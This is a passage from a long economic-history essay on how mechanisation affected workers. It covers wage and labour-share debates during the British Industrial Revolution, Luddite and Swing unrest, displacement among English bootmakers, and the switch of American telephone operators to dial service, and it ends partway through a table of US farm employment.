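Economic historians have argued for decades over how much pay rose, mostly because they disagree about prices. Feinstein (1998), in *Pessimism Perpetuated*, allowed for unemployment, the number of dependants and the costs of town life, and found that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s. Gregory Clark, the leading optimist, found no lasting rise before 1800 in *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004* (2005), which used the pay of building workers, but his later figures show real wages rising by 46.5% between 1780 and 1840. A series by Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf shows a 35% rise.

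Clark also thinks that output grew more slowly than most historians believe, by 29% per person between 1760 and 1860 instead of 73%. If he is right on both points, workers gained more than capitalists did. Allen disputes both. In *Pessimism Preserved* (2007) he combined the best parts of Clark's and Feinstein's price indices, and the result was much closer to Feinstein's. On output, Clark had raised the estimate of national income in 1801, which implies less growth afterwards. He did so because rents on charity land suggested that landlords were hiding income from the tax collector. Allen replied that those rents came from new leases, which inflation had pushed above average rents. Estimates of national income made at the time ranged from £204 million to £243 million, on either side of the £232 million that earlier historians had accepted. Even Clark's own wage series contains a pause, though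 a shallower one.

Nicholas Crafts, whose early output estimates Allen had used, made a more damaging criticism. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2020) kept Allen's earnings series but took its output figures from a new study by Stephen Broadberry and colleagues. On these figures, output per worker rose by 38% between 1780 and 1840, rather than Allen's 46%.

Crafts also pointed out that wages can be adjusted for prices in two ways. Workers care what their wages will buy, while employers compare wages with the price of what workers make. The two measures diverged because exported manufactures such as cotton cloth became much cheaper. Between 1770 and 1840, wages rose by 27% relative to the prices of what workers bought and by 40% relative to the prices of what the economy produced, while output per worker rose by 44%. Labour's share depends on the second measure,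 which uses the same prices as output.

| Labour's share of national income | Allen (2009) | Crafts | Clark (2010) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 56.5% | 61.0% | 58.4% |
| 1800 | 55.8% | 55.8% | 57.7% |
| 1830 | 49.9% | 60.7% | 62.4% |
| 1860 | 44.4% | 60.2% | 65.1% |

In Crafts's version, profits still rose as a share of national income, from 17% in 1770 to 31% in 1860, but almost entirely at the expense of landowners, whose share fell from 22% to 8.5%.

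Allen had foreseen part of this objection. He also calculated the shares from money values, which need no price index, and labour's share still fell from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841. The disagreement is therefore about how large Britain's money income was, and on this the newer data support Crafts. Allen's own 2019 estimates, which Crafts reproduces, also support him. They are based on contemporary tables of social classes and put labour's share at 56.6% in both 1798 and 1846.

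If capitalists did not take the gains from workers, wages must have grown slowly mainly because the gains were small. Crafts estimates that total factor productivity, the growth in output that extra labour, capital and land do not explain, rose by only 0.3–0.4% a year before 1830 and by about 0.6% a year over the next three decades. Famous inventions changed a small part of the economy, and even in 1851 textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13% of workers. Steam power added about 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1800 and 1830. Its contribution peaked at 0.4 points between 1850 and 1870, nearly a century after James Watt's patent. The Economics Observatory, a British website on economic research, dates the take-off in productivity to about 1820, when people living through a post-war slump would hardly have noticed it.

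Population growth rose from 0.36% a year between 1700 and 1770 to 1.13% a year over the following half-century. Based on how wages had responded to population growth in earlier times, Crafts calculates that the extra people should have cut real wages by about a quarter by 1820. Real wages instead rose by 12%.

The evidence still supports a pause in living standards. On Crafts's figures, workers' buying power rose by 2% between 1790 and 1820, while output per worker rose by 11%. A large shift of income from workers to capitalists is much more doubtful. Even so, Crafts describes mechanisation as devastating for some workers, such as handloom weavers.

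### The Luddites

Workers whose pay was falling had few lawful ways to resist. Almost none could vote, and Acts of 1799 and 1800 had banned them from combining to raise wages. In 1811 stocking knitters in Nottinghamshire began breaking their employers' knitting frames in the name of Ned Ludd, a leader who probably never existed. They targeted employers who cut rates, took on people without an apprenticeship, or used wide frames to make cheap stockings that were cut from a sheet of fabric and sewn together. The historian Eric Hobsbawm described such machine-breaking as "collective bargaining by riot". Most of the knitters did not object to the frame itself, which had been invented more than two hundred years earlier.

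In Yorkshire, workers complained about the machines. Croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, were well-paid craftsmen until mills installed shearing frames that needed much less skill. In Lancashire, crowds attacked factories that used power looms in 1812, when such looms were still rare. War had closed export markets and food was expensive, which also contributed to the distress of those years.

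The government sent about 12,000 troops to the disturbed counties, and in 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. That April, Yorkshire Luddites failed to storm a defended mill at Rawfolds, and a few weeks later some of them murdered a mill owner, William Horsfall. The authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813. Some Nottinghamshire knitters won higher rates for a while, but the croppers made no lasting gains, and their craft died out within a generation.

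### Threshing machines and Captain Swing

The largest wave of unrest came from farm workers. It began in Kent in August 1830 and grew to more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties by 1832, including arson, looting and attacks on officials. Many farmers received threatening letters signed "Captain Swing". In the second half of 1830, rioters attacked 514 threshing machines.

Before machines, labourers threshed by hand in winter, beating the crop with a flail, a hinged wooden stick, to separate the grain from its husks. This work could provide up to half their winter income. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, and farmers bought many more of them after 1810 as prices fell. Horse-driven machines raised output per worker fivefold, and water-driven ones tenfold. The machines needed only horses, women and boys, and created no skilled jobs for the men they replaced.

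Historians had long listed threshing machines among the causes of the riots, along with a poor harvest, low poor relief and news of revolution in France and Belgium. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tried to measure how much the machines contributed. They searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 for the words "threshing machine" and found 549 advertisements, either for the sale or rent of farms that had a machine or from makers who listed their customers. They added the machines mentioned in official surveys of farming, then matched the result to other researchers' record of the riots, compiled from court papers and newspapers. The data cover 9,674 parishes, of which about 5% had a recorded machine and 14% had at least one riot.

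The chance of a riot was 13.6% in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1% in parishes with one or more. After allowing for population density, the share of farm workers, distance from the first riot and other differences, each additional machine was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 more riots, compared with an average of 0.31 riots per parish.

That comparison could be misleading. Farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying machines, which would hide part of the effect. The newspapers also missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had appeared in an advertisement.

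Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type, which affected where farmers bought machines but should have had no other link to unrest. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes entirely on heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with none. Soil type was unrelated to riots before 1830, to spending on the poor or to the share of people working on farms. Using only the differences in machine numbers explained by soil, they found that each extra machine led to 6.4 to 6.6 more riots.

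This estimate is about seventeen times the simple one, a large gap to attribute to missing advertisements and cautious farmers. It would be too high if workers in wheat districts had some other grievance in 1830, such as a longer idle winter. Caprettini and Voth also lacked the data to control for discontent with poor relief or competition from Irish migrants. The evidence that machines caused riots is good, but how many riots each machine caused is uncertain.

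Caprettini and Voth divided the parishes by their distance from 15 manufacturing centres. The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the nearer half as in the farther half, probably because labourers there could leave for work in the towns. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land on which poor families had kept a cow or a few sheep. Caprettini and Voth call both results suggestive, because soil predicts machines too weakly within the smaller groups and they had to rely on the simple comparison.

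Soldiers put the riots down, and special courts passed 252 death sentences. The authorities executed 19 of the condemned men and transported most of the others to Australia. The riots delayed mechanisation for some labourers. The 2017 working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that areas with riots adopted new technology and took out patents more slowly for decades, although the published article does not repeat this. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck have argued that fear of revolution helped to pass the Reform Act of 1832, which extended the vote, but not to farm labourers. Two years later Parliament made poor relief harsher. Voth told the American Economic Association that the more jobs technology destroys, the more a country needs a welfare system to support the people who lose them.

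### How the gains spread after 1850

Allen attributes most of the rise in pay after mid-century to the growth of capital. Cheap American grain from the 1870s and emigration to North America and Australia also raised real wages, but his model produces most of the rise without either. In Crafts's account, pay rose because there was more output to share as steam spread to railways, ships and a wider range of factories. The two explanations are compatible, since steam engines and railways were a large part of the new capital.

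Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on new work and on extra hiring in related industries. New work was already appearing during the pause. The number of families in lower-middle-class occupations rose from 253,000 (8.6% of all families) in 1798 to 649,000 (15.4%) in 1846. These counts do not show how many of those families came from weaving or spinning households.

Political reform is a less likely cause of the start of the recovery, because pay had already been rising for decades when many working men in towns gained the vote in 1867 and trade unions gained secure legal status in 1871. Both reforms may have helped workers keep a larger share of later gains.

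Few historians now doubt that industrialisation eventually made British workers better off, but they disagree about when. According to an entry in Econlib's encyclopedia, pessimists see no marked improvement until the 1840s or 1850s, while most optimists see one by the 1810s or 1820s. The gains came too late for many of the people who had lived through the change. On Crafts's figures, someone who started work at 15 in 1800 was 45 by the time average buying power had risen by 5%, and 65 before it had risen by a third.

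## English bootmakers, 1851–1911

Bootmaking began to mechanise in the late 1850s, when British pay had at last started to rise. England had about 220,000 bootmakers in 1851, roughly one worker in thirty. Over the next sixty years, bootmaking's hand trades shrank by about two-thirds, yet few of the men in them seem to have lost their jobs. The evidence comes mainly from *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2024), a doctoral thesis for which the economic historian Hillary Vipond followed individual bootmakers from one census to the next.

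In the old trade, workers did everything by hand: they cut the leather, stitched the upper, attached the sole and finished the boot. Binders, mostly women, sewed the uppers, and cordwainers, mostly men, made shoes. The Singer sewing machine took over the binders' stitching in the United States in 1852. Organised workers kept it out of England in 1855, but employers there were using it by 1858. Platypus Economics, a newsletter that has reported on Vipond's work, mentions a district where thousands of bootmakers struck for more than a year against the new technology. Workers who used it could make over four times as much as those who kept to the old methods. Once stitching was fast, employers looked for ways to speed up the other steps.

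### Turning census answers into tasks

Every British census from 1851 to 1911 asked people to describe their occupation. Some answered in one word, while others listed their tools, materials or employees. The General Register Office, which ran the census, received hundreds of thousands of different answers, too many to analyse in detail, so its clerks sorted people into about 800 industries. A village shoemaker and a man who riveted soles in a factory both counted as bootmakers. Historians who relied on these categories could count bootmakers but could not see how their work was changing.

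A modern project to digitise the census kept the original answers as well as the industry codes. In *Granular Occupational Data in 19th Century Britain*, Vipond (2022) used those answers to classify workers by task. For each industry she identified a set of tasks that covered at least 95% of its workers, then assigned each person one of them. Someone who wrote "boot and shoe binder" was classed as a binder, and a master who listed his four men, four women and five apprentices was classed as a maker. This produced about 15,000 categories in place of 800. For the thesis she used machine learning to read the answers in 180 million census records. Software cannot recover details that people left out, so a man who wrote only "bootmaker" might have made whole boots at home or tended one machine in a factory.

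Vipond then linked the records of the same person in different censuses. Names and ages alone cannot distinguish one John Smith from another, but the British census also recorded birthplaces, and she found that this made highly accurate links possible. She had no list of true matches, so she developed a way to judge the quality of the links without one. Her findings on displacement held under a range of linking rules.

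Linking a bootmaker to the wrong person in another census would usually exaggerate displacement, because only about one worker in thirty was a bootmaker and the wrong person would nearly always have a different trade. Missing links are a bigger worry. People who emigrated or died do not appear in later English censuses, and bootmakers without work were perhaps more likely to do either.

### What was lost and what was created

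Between 1851 and 1911, 152,000 artisan jobs disappeared from English bootmaking and 144,000 new jobs appeared. The industry had about 213,000 workers in 1911, only 3% fewer than in 1851, but roughly two-thirds of them did new kinds of work. Many were machinists, riveters and operators, and factories also needed foremen, managers and clerks. The sewing machine did not cause every job loss. Vipond thought cordwainers had probably lost out to increasing specialisation rather than to any one invention.

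Employment held up partly because machines made boots cheaper and people bought more of them. Platypus Economics compares this with the economist William Stanley Jevons's observation that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. But England's population also roughly doubled over these sixty years, so sales would have grown even at the old prices. Because the trade stayed the same size while the population grew, it employed a much smaller share of the population by 1911.

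The old jobs declined in every county, while nearly half of the new ones were in Leicestershire and Northamptonshire, which each gained more than 30,000 bootmakers. Nearly every county lost 90% of its binders. The new sewing machinists were also mostly women and did the same stitching by machine, but binders outside these two counties would usually have had to move to become machinists, as hand spinners had to do to reach the mills. The job counts do not show how many machinists had been binders. They also do not show whether the new work paid better, because the census did not ask about earnings.

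### Fewer beginners

The linked records show that incumbents, "particularly men", were rarely displaced. The artisan trade shrank because young men stopped joining it. Hillary Vipond's profile on the London School of Economics website describes a "collapse in the entry rates of young workers".

In preliminary results published under the same title as the thesis, Vipond (2020) had estimated that about 30,000 women had suffered technological unemployment and 110,000 men had been displaced. She was then still asking whether bootmakers had moved or changed trade. When she followed individuals, her estimate of displacement fell drastically, although her estimate of lost jobs barely changed.

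The result is less certain for women, who are hard to trace from one census to the next because most took their husband's surname when they married. Binders' work also disappeared especially fast.

It is also unclear why young men stayed away. In the thesis, Vipond writes that they increasingly chose not to enter the trade. In the abstract of a later paper, which the blog Marginal Revolution quoted in 2026, she writes that "opportunities vanish for new entrants". Young men may have turned down apprenticeships because they had better offers, or masters may have stopped offering apprenticeships. Artisans' pay would help to settle the question, because it should have risen if masters could not find apprentices and fallen if they had no work to give.

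### Why speed matters

In a hypothetical trade of 1,000 people, 3% leave each year because they retire or quit for ordinary reasons. While demand is steady, employers hire 30 beginners a year. If demand falls by 2%, employers need 980 workers and already have 970, so they hire only 10. Hiring falls by two-thirds, but nobody loses a job. If demand falls by 10%, employers need only 900 of the remaining 970, and 70 people, or 7% of the original workforce, lose their jobs within a year.

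| Fall in demand in one year | People who leave anyway | Beginners hired | Incumbents displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 2% | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| 3% | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 30 | 0 | 70 |

When demand for workers in a trade falls, only would-be beginners miss out until demand is falling faster than workers leave the trade. By then hiring has already stopped, and incumbents start to lose their jobs.

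Who bears a decline of a given size also depends on its speed. If demand falls by 2% a year, the trade takes about 34 years to halve, and all 500 jobs disappear as workers retire or quit. At 10% a year, it halves in less than seven years, and employers cut 350 of the 500 jobs by dismissing workers.

Nearly all bootmakers in 1851 were artisans. Assuming all 220,000 were, artisan jobs fell to about 68,000 by 1911, an average of 2% a year. By G. H. Wood's count, the number of handloom weavers fell by more than 9% a year between 1833 and 1847. Bootmaking is close to the slow case in the example, and handloom weaving is close to the fast one. American telephone operators faced an even more abrupt change, because their exchanges could switch to dialling overnight.

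The number of binders fell faster than the number of other bootmakers. It fell by 90% between 1858 and 1911, or more than 4% a year even if the decline was steady. If binders had left the trade at the example's rate of 3% a year, some would have lost their jobs. But many women left paid work when they married or had children, so the actual rate was probably higher.

Exit rates also change as a trade declines. Young workers are the most likely to quit, so a trade that stops hiring them has fewer people quitting at first and more people retiring later. Falling pay can push people out too. In a census, a bootmaker who left because he could no longer live on his earnings looks the same as one who left for a better job.

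Vipond told Platypus Economics that the pace of change was very important because it was slow enough for older workers to stay in the trade. In her thesis, she concludes that a slow transition calls for new opportunities for young people more than retraining for displaced workers. Hiring of young workers has fallen since generative AI arrived, which has revived the issue.

A fast transition can also do lasting damage if retraining places are limited. In the model in *Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026), displaced workers wait for a training place, and some become discouraged and stop looking for work for good. If two economies in the model end up with the same amount of automation, the one that gets there faster permanently loses more workers. In the example above, courses with room for 20 people a year would train about 140 of the 350 displaced workers by the time the trade had halved.

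### Transitions that wait for a new generation

Young workers did most of the adjusting in other cases besides bootmaking. In *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024) compared the spread of electricity and assembly lines in factories after 1900 with the spread of computing and communications technology after 1980, both in the United States. They measured each occupation's exposure by how many of its workers were in industries that relied on the new technology, and followed men's employment in the more exposed occupations for forty years.

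After 1900, employment in the exposed occupations, such as machinists and toolmakers, grew quickly, and the response of younger men was only 21% larger than that of men aged 30 to 64. After 1980, pay in the exposed occupations, which included scientists and managers, rose within a decade, but their share of employment did not grow until after 2000. Nearly all of that growth came from men under 30, whose response was 124% larger than that of older men. The early rise in pay suggests that employers wanted more of these workers long before they could get them. If employment had grown late because computers spread slowly, pay would have risen late too.

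Adão and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call skill specificity, which is how far the skills a new technology needs differ from those workers already have. In their model, an invention raises pay in the work that uses it. If experienced workers' skills transfer easily, many of them switch to that work and the extra pay soon shrinks. If not, few switch and the extra pay lasts longer. Young people choose what to learn by comparing the pay they expect over their whole careers, so more of them train for the new work. Employment then shifts gradually as they replace older workers.

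With everything else unchanged, the model matches the computing period when incumbents do not respond to higher pay in the short run, and the factory period when they respond strongly. Skill specificity could therefore explain the difference between the periods, but the match does not prove that it does, because Adão and colleagues chose these settings partly to fit the evidence.

They also have some direct evidence from comparing occupations by their mix of manual, routine and cognitive tasks. They found that computing favoured occupations with an unusual mix, while factory technology did not. They had no comparable task data for 1900, so they used modern scores for both periods and assumed that occupations ranked in roughly the same order in both.

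In the model, the slower transition is worth less because most of the gains come later and go to future generations. In *Skill Specificity and the Pace of Technological Change* (2025), the same economists write that artificial intelligence could follow either pattern. Many people may be able to use language models with their existing skills, but more advanced applications may need skills that few workers can easily acquire.

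### Losses that a headcount misses

Adão and colleagues studied who moves into growing occupations, while Vipond studied who leaves a shrinking one. An artisan may stay in a declining trade because customers still want his boots, or because he cannot do other work. Vipond stresses the first reason, since slow adoption left some demand for the old skills. The second is more likely when skills are specific to the trade. The next census would list either artisan as a bootmaker, though the one who stayed for lack of other work may be earning much less.

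A study that only checked whether handloom weavers were still weaving in the 1820s would have found very little displacement, even though their pay was falling. Bootmakers who stayed in the trade may also have worked longer hours for less money, or had weeks without orders that a census taken every ten years would not record.

Bootmakers also had better alternatives than the weavers did, because pay across Britain was rising while bootmaking mechanised. A young man who did not become a bootmaker in 1880 entered a much stronger labour market than a weaver's son did in 1820. The slow pace of mechanisation may therefore not be the only reason the change was gentler for bootmakers.

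Schneider and Vipond (2023) warn in *The Past and Future of Work* that a historical comparison gives poor predictions unless the two changes are of similar scale. Bootmaking was a large trade, but it employed a much smaller share of the population than hand spinning had.

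## American telephone operators, 1920–1940

An American telephone operator could lose her job in one night, when technicians disconnected the switchboard and customers began dialling their own calls. English bootmaking, by contrast, mechanised slowly enough for most of its older men to stay in the trade. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) studied the women who were operators at the time and the younger women who might have followed them. Later generations of young women were about as likely to have a job as earlier ones. The former operators did worse, and the older ones were the most likely to stop working.

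### The job and the women who did it

Each telephone line ran to an exchange, which typically served up to 10,000 subscribers. An operator there connected each call by plugging a wire into the right socket on a switchboard. Every new subscriber could call all the existing ones, so the number of possible connections grew much faster than the number of telephones, and in large cities calls had to pass through more operators.

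AT&T, which ran most of the network through regional companies, at first employed mostly men as operators but soon decided that young women suited the work better. It looked for women with good eyesight and hearing, a pleasing voice, quick hands and the patience to stay calm with rude customers. It did not hire Black operators until after 1940. The pace was exhausting, but former operators described the job as better paid and more interesting than factory work. In a 1926 survey of office salaries in large cities, switchboard operators typically earned about $22 a week, slightly more than typists.

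By the early 1920s AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and about half its workers were operators. Roughly 4% of young, white, American-born working women were operators in 1920. Many more did the job at some point, because up to 40% of operators left each year. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that about 14% of white American-born women born around 1900 were operators at some time between 1910 and 1940. Most stayed only a few years, but some made a career of it.

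### One city at a time

Automatic switches existed by the early 1890s, but AT&T did not advise its regional companies to adopt them until 1917. In a companion study, Feigenbaum and Gross explain that the firm had organised nearly everything else around its operators and had to adapt the rest of the business before it could replace them. Even then, the switches were profitable only in larger markets. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919 and did not replace its last manual switchboards until 1978, according to the blog Conversable Economist. Dial telephones made up 32% of AT&T's telephones in 1930 and 60% in 1940.

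Telephone companies spent two or three years preparing an exchange for its cutover, the change to dial. They needed approval from regulators, new equipment, new directories and a dial telephone for every customer. The cutover itself took a few minutes, usually at midnight on a Saturday. From then on, turning the dial sent electrical pulses that moved switches at the exchange until they completed the circuit.

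AT&T's engineers expected dial service to cut the number of operators in large cities by up to 80%. The company still needed some operators for long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies. This work was more complex and went mostly to older, more experienced women. Dial service also created jobs for technicians, nearly all of them men.

High turnover could in principle have reduced dismissals. If 40% of operators left each year, a company that stopped hiring two years before a cutover would have shed 64% of them without dismissing anyone. But the company needed enough operators to connect every call by hand until the cutover.

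The makeup of the operator workforce changed more than its size. Telephone companies employed about 182,000 operators in 1930 and 153,000 in 1940, a fall of 16%. The number of young, white, American-born women among them fell from about 108,000 to 42,000, while the number of other operators rose from about 74,000 to 110,000. The network kept growing, and Conversable Economist puts the number of women working as operators for telephone companies in 1950 at about 350,000.

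### Lawrence and Lowell

The regional companies decided when each exchange would switch to dial, and similar places could switch years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924. Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939. Worcester, slightly larger but with similar industries, switched in June 1930.

These gaps make it possible to separate the effect of dial service from other changes. More girls were finishing high school in the 1920s, which reduced the share of teenagers at work in every city. If the share of young women with jobs fell by five points in both Lawrence and Lowell between 1920 and 1930, dial service probably made no difference. If it fell by seven points in Lawrence and five in Lowell, the extra two points are an estimate of the effect.

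Feigenbaum and Gross compared 2,846 cities that had no more than 100,000 people in 1920. They dated each city's switch to dial using an AT&T list compiled in 1937 and more than 26,000 newspaper pages, and found that 261 of the cities had switched by the 1940 census. They left larger cities out of the main analysis because AT&T converted them exchange by exchange over many years.

AT&T tended to start with larger and richer cities, which would make the comparison misleading if jobs there were already becoming easier to find. Feigenbaum and Gross compared cities of similar size and adjusted for the job growth expected from each city's mix of industries. They also found that, in the decade before a cutover, young women's employment had been changing in much the same way as in cities where no cutover was about to happen.

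### Later generations

Feigenbaum and Gross first looked at white American-born women aged 16 to 25 in each census from 1910 to 1940. Each census captured different women, so the results compare each generation with the one before it. After a cutover, the number working as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%. This eliminated nearly 2% of the group's jobs in the city, and those jobs did not come back.

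The share of young women with any job hardly changed, rising by an estimated 0.03 percentage points from an average of about 40%. The cutovers also had no detectable effect on how many were married or in school. But the employment estimate is imprecise. The lost operator jobs amounted to 0.66 points on the same scale, and if employment had really fallen by that much, chance alone would have produced an estimate this far off about one time in ten. Employment most likely recovered completely, though it may have recovered only partly.

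The jobs that young women did instead are easier to see:

| Change in share of working young women, in percentage points | Ages 16–20 | Ages 21–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.88 | −1.16 |
| Restaurant workers | +1.20 | +0.44 |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | +0.49 | +0.55 |
| Beauty parlour workers | +0.12 | +0.11 |
| Sales clerks | +0.18 | −0.02 |
| Office machine operators | +0.03 | +0.06 |
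| Other office clerks | −0.21 | −0.31 |

Only the figures for operators, restaurant workers and secretarial workers are large enough to mean much. Women in their early twenties moved about equally into secretarial work, which paid about the same as operating, and restaurant work, which paid less. For teenagers, restaurant work offset nearly two-thirds of the loss of operator jobs. The typical pay of teenagers' occupations fell by about 2%. That is surprisingly large given that fewer than 2% of them changed jobs, so the exact figure is doubtful, but the direction fits the move into restaurants. The next generation's employment did not fall, but some of its younger members probably had worse jobs.

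### The women who were already operators

To learn what happened to incumbent operators, Feigenbaum and Gross had to find the same women ten years later, when many had taken a husband's surname. They give the example of Daisy Fay in *The Great Gatsby*, who would appear in the 1930 census as Daisy Buchanan.

Feigenbaum and Gross solved the problem with FamilySearch, a website where people build family trees and attach old records to their ancestors. A descendant who knows a woman's married name can attach both her 1920 and 1930 census entries to the same page. Feigenbaum and Gross began with about 157,000 operators from the 1920 and 1930 censuses and traced some 27,500, roughly one in six, to the next census. Women from large families were easier to trace, as were women from places with many Mormons, because the Mormon church runs the site. Feigenbaum and Gross gave more weight to the kinds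 of women who were harder to find, and checked that cutovers did not affect the chance of finding someone.

They were then able to match about three-quarters of the operators to other working women of similar age from the same neighbourhood, with the same race, marital status and so on. The table compares operators whose city changed to dial during the decade with those whose city did not, after allowing for how the matched women in each city had fared.

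| Effect of a cutover ten years on, in percentage points | All ages | 16–20 | 21–25 | 26 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still an operator at a telephone company | −8.7 | −5.0 | −7.4 | −13.9 |
| Working at all | −4.2 | −4.1 | −2.6 | −6.6 |
| In a lower-paid occupation than before, among those still working | +10.5 | +7.4 | +12.5 | +9.0 |

The cutover to dial service eliminated most operator jobs, but its effect on whether operators stayed in the job looks small because most would have left within ten years anyway. In cities without dial service, operators were about 25 percentage points more likely than their neighbours to be operators a decade later, and a cutover removed about a third of that difference. Women over 25 at the first census had the most to lose, since many had made operating their career. Without a cutover, the difference among them was 40 points.

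Few of the displaced women found similar work. A city's cutover to dial service raised their chance of having another kind of job in the telephone industry by one percentage point, and it barely changed their chance of running a switchboard for another employer, such as a hotel. Older operators became somewhat more likely to move to another city. The operators who kept working were in occupations that typically paid about 5% less than the occupations of operators in cities without dial service.

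The evidence is fairly clear that older operators were more likely to leave work altogether, but less clear on which age group took the largest cut in pay. When Feigenbaum and Gross made a stricter comparison of each operator with her own matched neighbours, they still found a fall in employment among women over 25, of 7.5 percentage points. But the increase in these women's probability of being in a lower-paid occupation shrank to 6.1 points, which could be due to chance, while for women aged 21 to 25 it grew to 18.6 points.

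*The Change from Manual to Dial Operation in the Telephone Industry*, a 1933 bulletin by Ethel Best of the US Department of Labor's Women's Bureau, reports on a survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year after losing their jobs, 18 of the women were working for the telephone company again, some of them in other cities. Another 33 had found work elsewhere: 10 in shops, 8 in offices, 7 on private switchboards, 4 in factories and the rest in jobs such as waitressing and nursing. The remaining 27, more than a third, were in neither group. Many of those who found work had first been unemployed and then earned less than before.

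The survey is small, and the Depression may have made it harder for these women to find work. But it records how many months individual women went without work and how far their pay fell, which the census does not show. Best also reported that telephone companies had asked local businesses to find jobs for the women, because there were enough of them to make this a matter of public interest.

A city's employment could thus recover without the women who had lost their jobs, as later happened in some American factory towns that faced competition from Chinese imports.

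### Why young women still found work

Young women may have kept their jobs by accepting lower pay. The census first recorded wages in 1940, so Feigenbaum and Gross looked at cities that had changed to dial within the previous two years. They compared young women's pay there with pay in other cities, and with the pay of men and older women. They found no sign that pay fell, but only 72 cities had changed that recently, and the results could not rule out a 10% change in either direction.

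Young white women's share of restaurant and secretarial jobs did not rise, which suggests that they did not push other workers out of them. In one set of estimates, the share of Black women who worked in restaurants fell slightly after cutovers, but the evidence for this was weak.

Dial service created little work for young women, either at the telephone companies or on private switchboards. Its effect on productivity in the rest of the economy must also have been tiny, because telephone companies usually raised their rates after a cutover and faster connections saved less than an hour and a half a year for each business telephone. Feigenbaum and Gross also checked whether electricity or motor vehicles had arrived at the same time, but the numbers of electricians, car mechanics and lorry drivers did not jump after cutovers.

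Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that employers found new uses for young women whom the telephone companies no longer hired. Acemoglu and Restrepo describe this process, in which automation frees workers and so encourages firms to invent tasks for them. For example, a doctor might hire a stenographer to take notes on patients. Stenographers already existed, but "medical stenographer" was a new job title in this period.

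To test the idea, they looked for industries in each city that had never before employed a typist, stenographer or secretary. Most of the growth in secretarial work after cutovers took place in those industries. They suggest that lawyers and doctors may have already wanted such staff but could not compete with the telephone company for them. They also searched old newspapers and found about 20% more "help wanted" advertisements mentioning typists or waitresses after cutovers, but no increase in those mentioning stenographers or secretaries.

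There is good evidence that new work emerged in offices, but secretarial jobs replaced only about a third of the lost operator jobs. Restaurant jobs replaced more than half, and Feigenbaum and Gross found no similar spread of waitresses into new industries. Drugstores were hiring more waitresses, but restaurants and hotels still employed over 90% of food service workers. Restaurants may simply have wanted more waitresses, or they may have hired more because more young women were looking for work and would accept lower pay. There is too little wage data to tell which.

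### Where the recovery was weaker

Young women did worse after cutovers in cities that depended on manufacturing. Factories there employed mostly men, so those cities probably had fewer offices and shops that could take on young women. In the quarter of cities with the least manufacturing, the share of young women at work rose by about two percentage points after a cutover, while in the quarter with the most it fell slightly.

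Feigenbaum and Gross also compared cities by how hard the Depression hit their area, measured by the fall in retail sales between 1929 and 1933. In the worst-hit quarter of cities, the share of young women with a job fell by about two percentage points after a cutover. That is three times the share who would have been operators, so the estimate probably includes some jobs that the slump itself destroyed. Still, the effect was steadily larger where the slump was deeper, which suggests that employers create new work for displaced workers more readily when customers are spending.

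### What telephone operators can and cannot tell us

The evidence is weakest on pay. Feigenbaum and Gross had no record of what any operator earned before and after a cutover. They ranked occupations by what women in them typically earned in 1940, so a former operator who became a badly paid secretary is counted as earning a typical secretary's pay. A woman who was out of work for three years and then found a similar job shows no loss. Losses to incumbents could therefore be larger than the estimates.

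It is also hard to say what counts as a loss in this period, because many women left paid work when they married. Only about 41% of the women in the linked sample were working ten years later. Some operators who lost their jobs would soon have left anyway, so the cutover cost them only months of pay. Others may have married or stayed at home because they had no job to go back to. Feigenbaum and Gross found no effect on marriage among younger operators and only weak evidence of one among older single women. In a workforce where most people expect to work until retirement, the same change would probably displace more people for longer.

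Operators also held only about 2% of women's jobs in 1920, a far smaller share than hand spinners had once held in Britain. Feigenbaum and Gross note that the share of women's jobs at risk was similar to the share of all American workers who are now cashiers or customer service staff, but they accept that robots, software and artificial intelligence could affect many more people. Cities might not be able to find other work for displaced workers if they made up a much larger share of the workforce.

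The operators' successors were also lucky to have good alternatives. They were white and American-born, and most had the education that offices wanted. Employers refused to hire Black women for many of the same jobs. Office work was expanding quickly. The share of American women working outside farming who had white-collar jobs rose from around 20% in 1900 to nearly half by 1950.

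## Farm workers and machines in the United States, 1920–1970

Farming employed 27% of the American labour force in 1920 and 6% in 1960, yet total employment kept growing. Economists often treat this as a model of painless adjustment. In 2017 the McKinsey Global Institute, a consultancy's research arm, cited this example in calling the historical record "largely reassuring". Boone and Wilse-Samson dispute that verdict in *Structural Change and Internal Labor Migration*, because workers who left farms in the 1930s fared much worse than those who left during the post-war boom.

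The numbers of farm workers and of people each one supplied, at home and abroad, come from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). The shares come from a separate USDA series, which included children aged 10 to 13 in 1920.

| Year | Farm workers | Share of the labour force | People supplied by each farm worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 13.4 million | 27% | 8.3 |
| 1930 | 12.5 million | 21% | 9.8 |
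| 1940 | 11.0 million | 17% | 10.8 |
| 1950 | 9.9 million | 12% | 14.6 |
| 1959 | 7.4 million | 6% (1960) | 23.7 |

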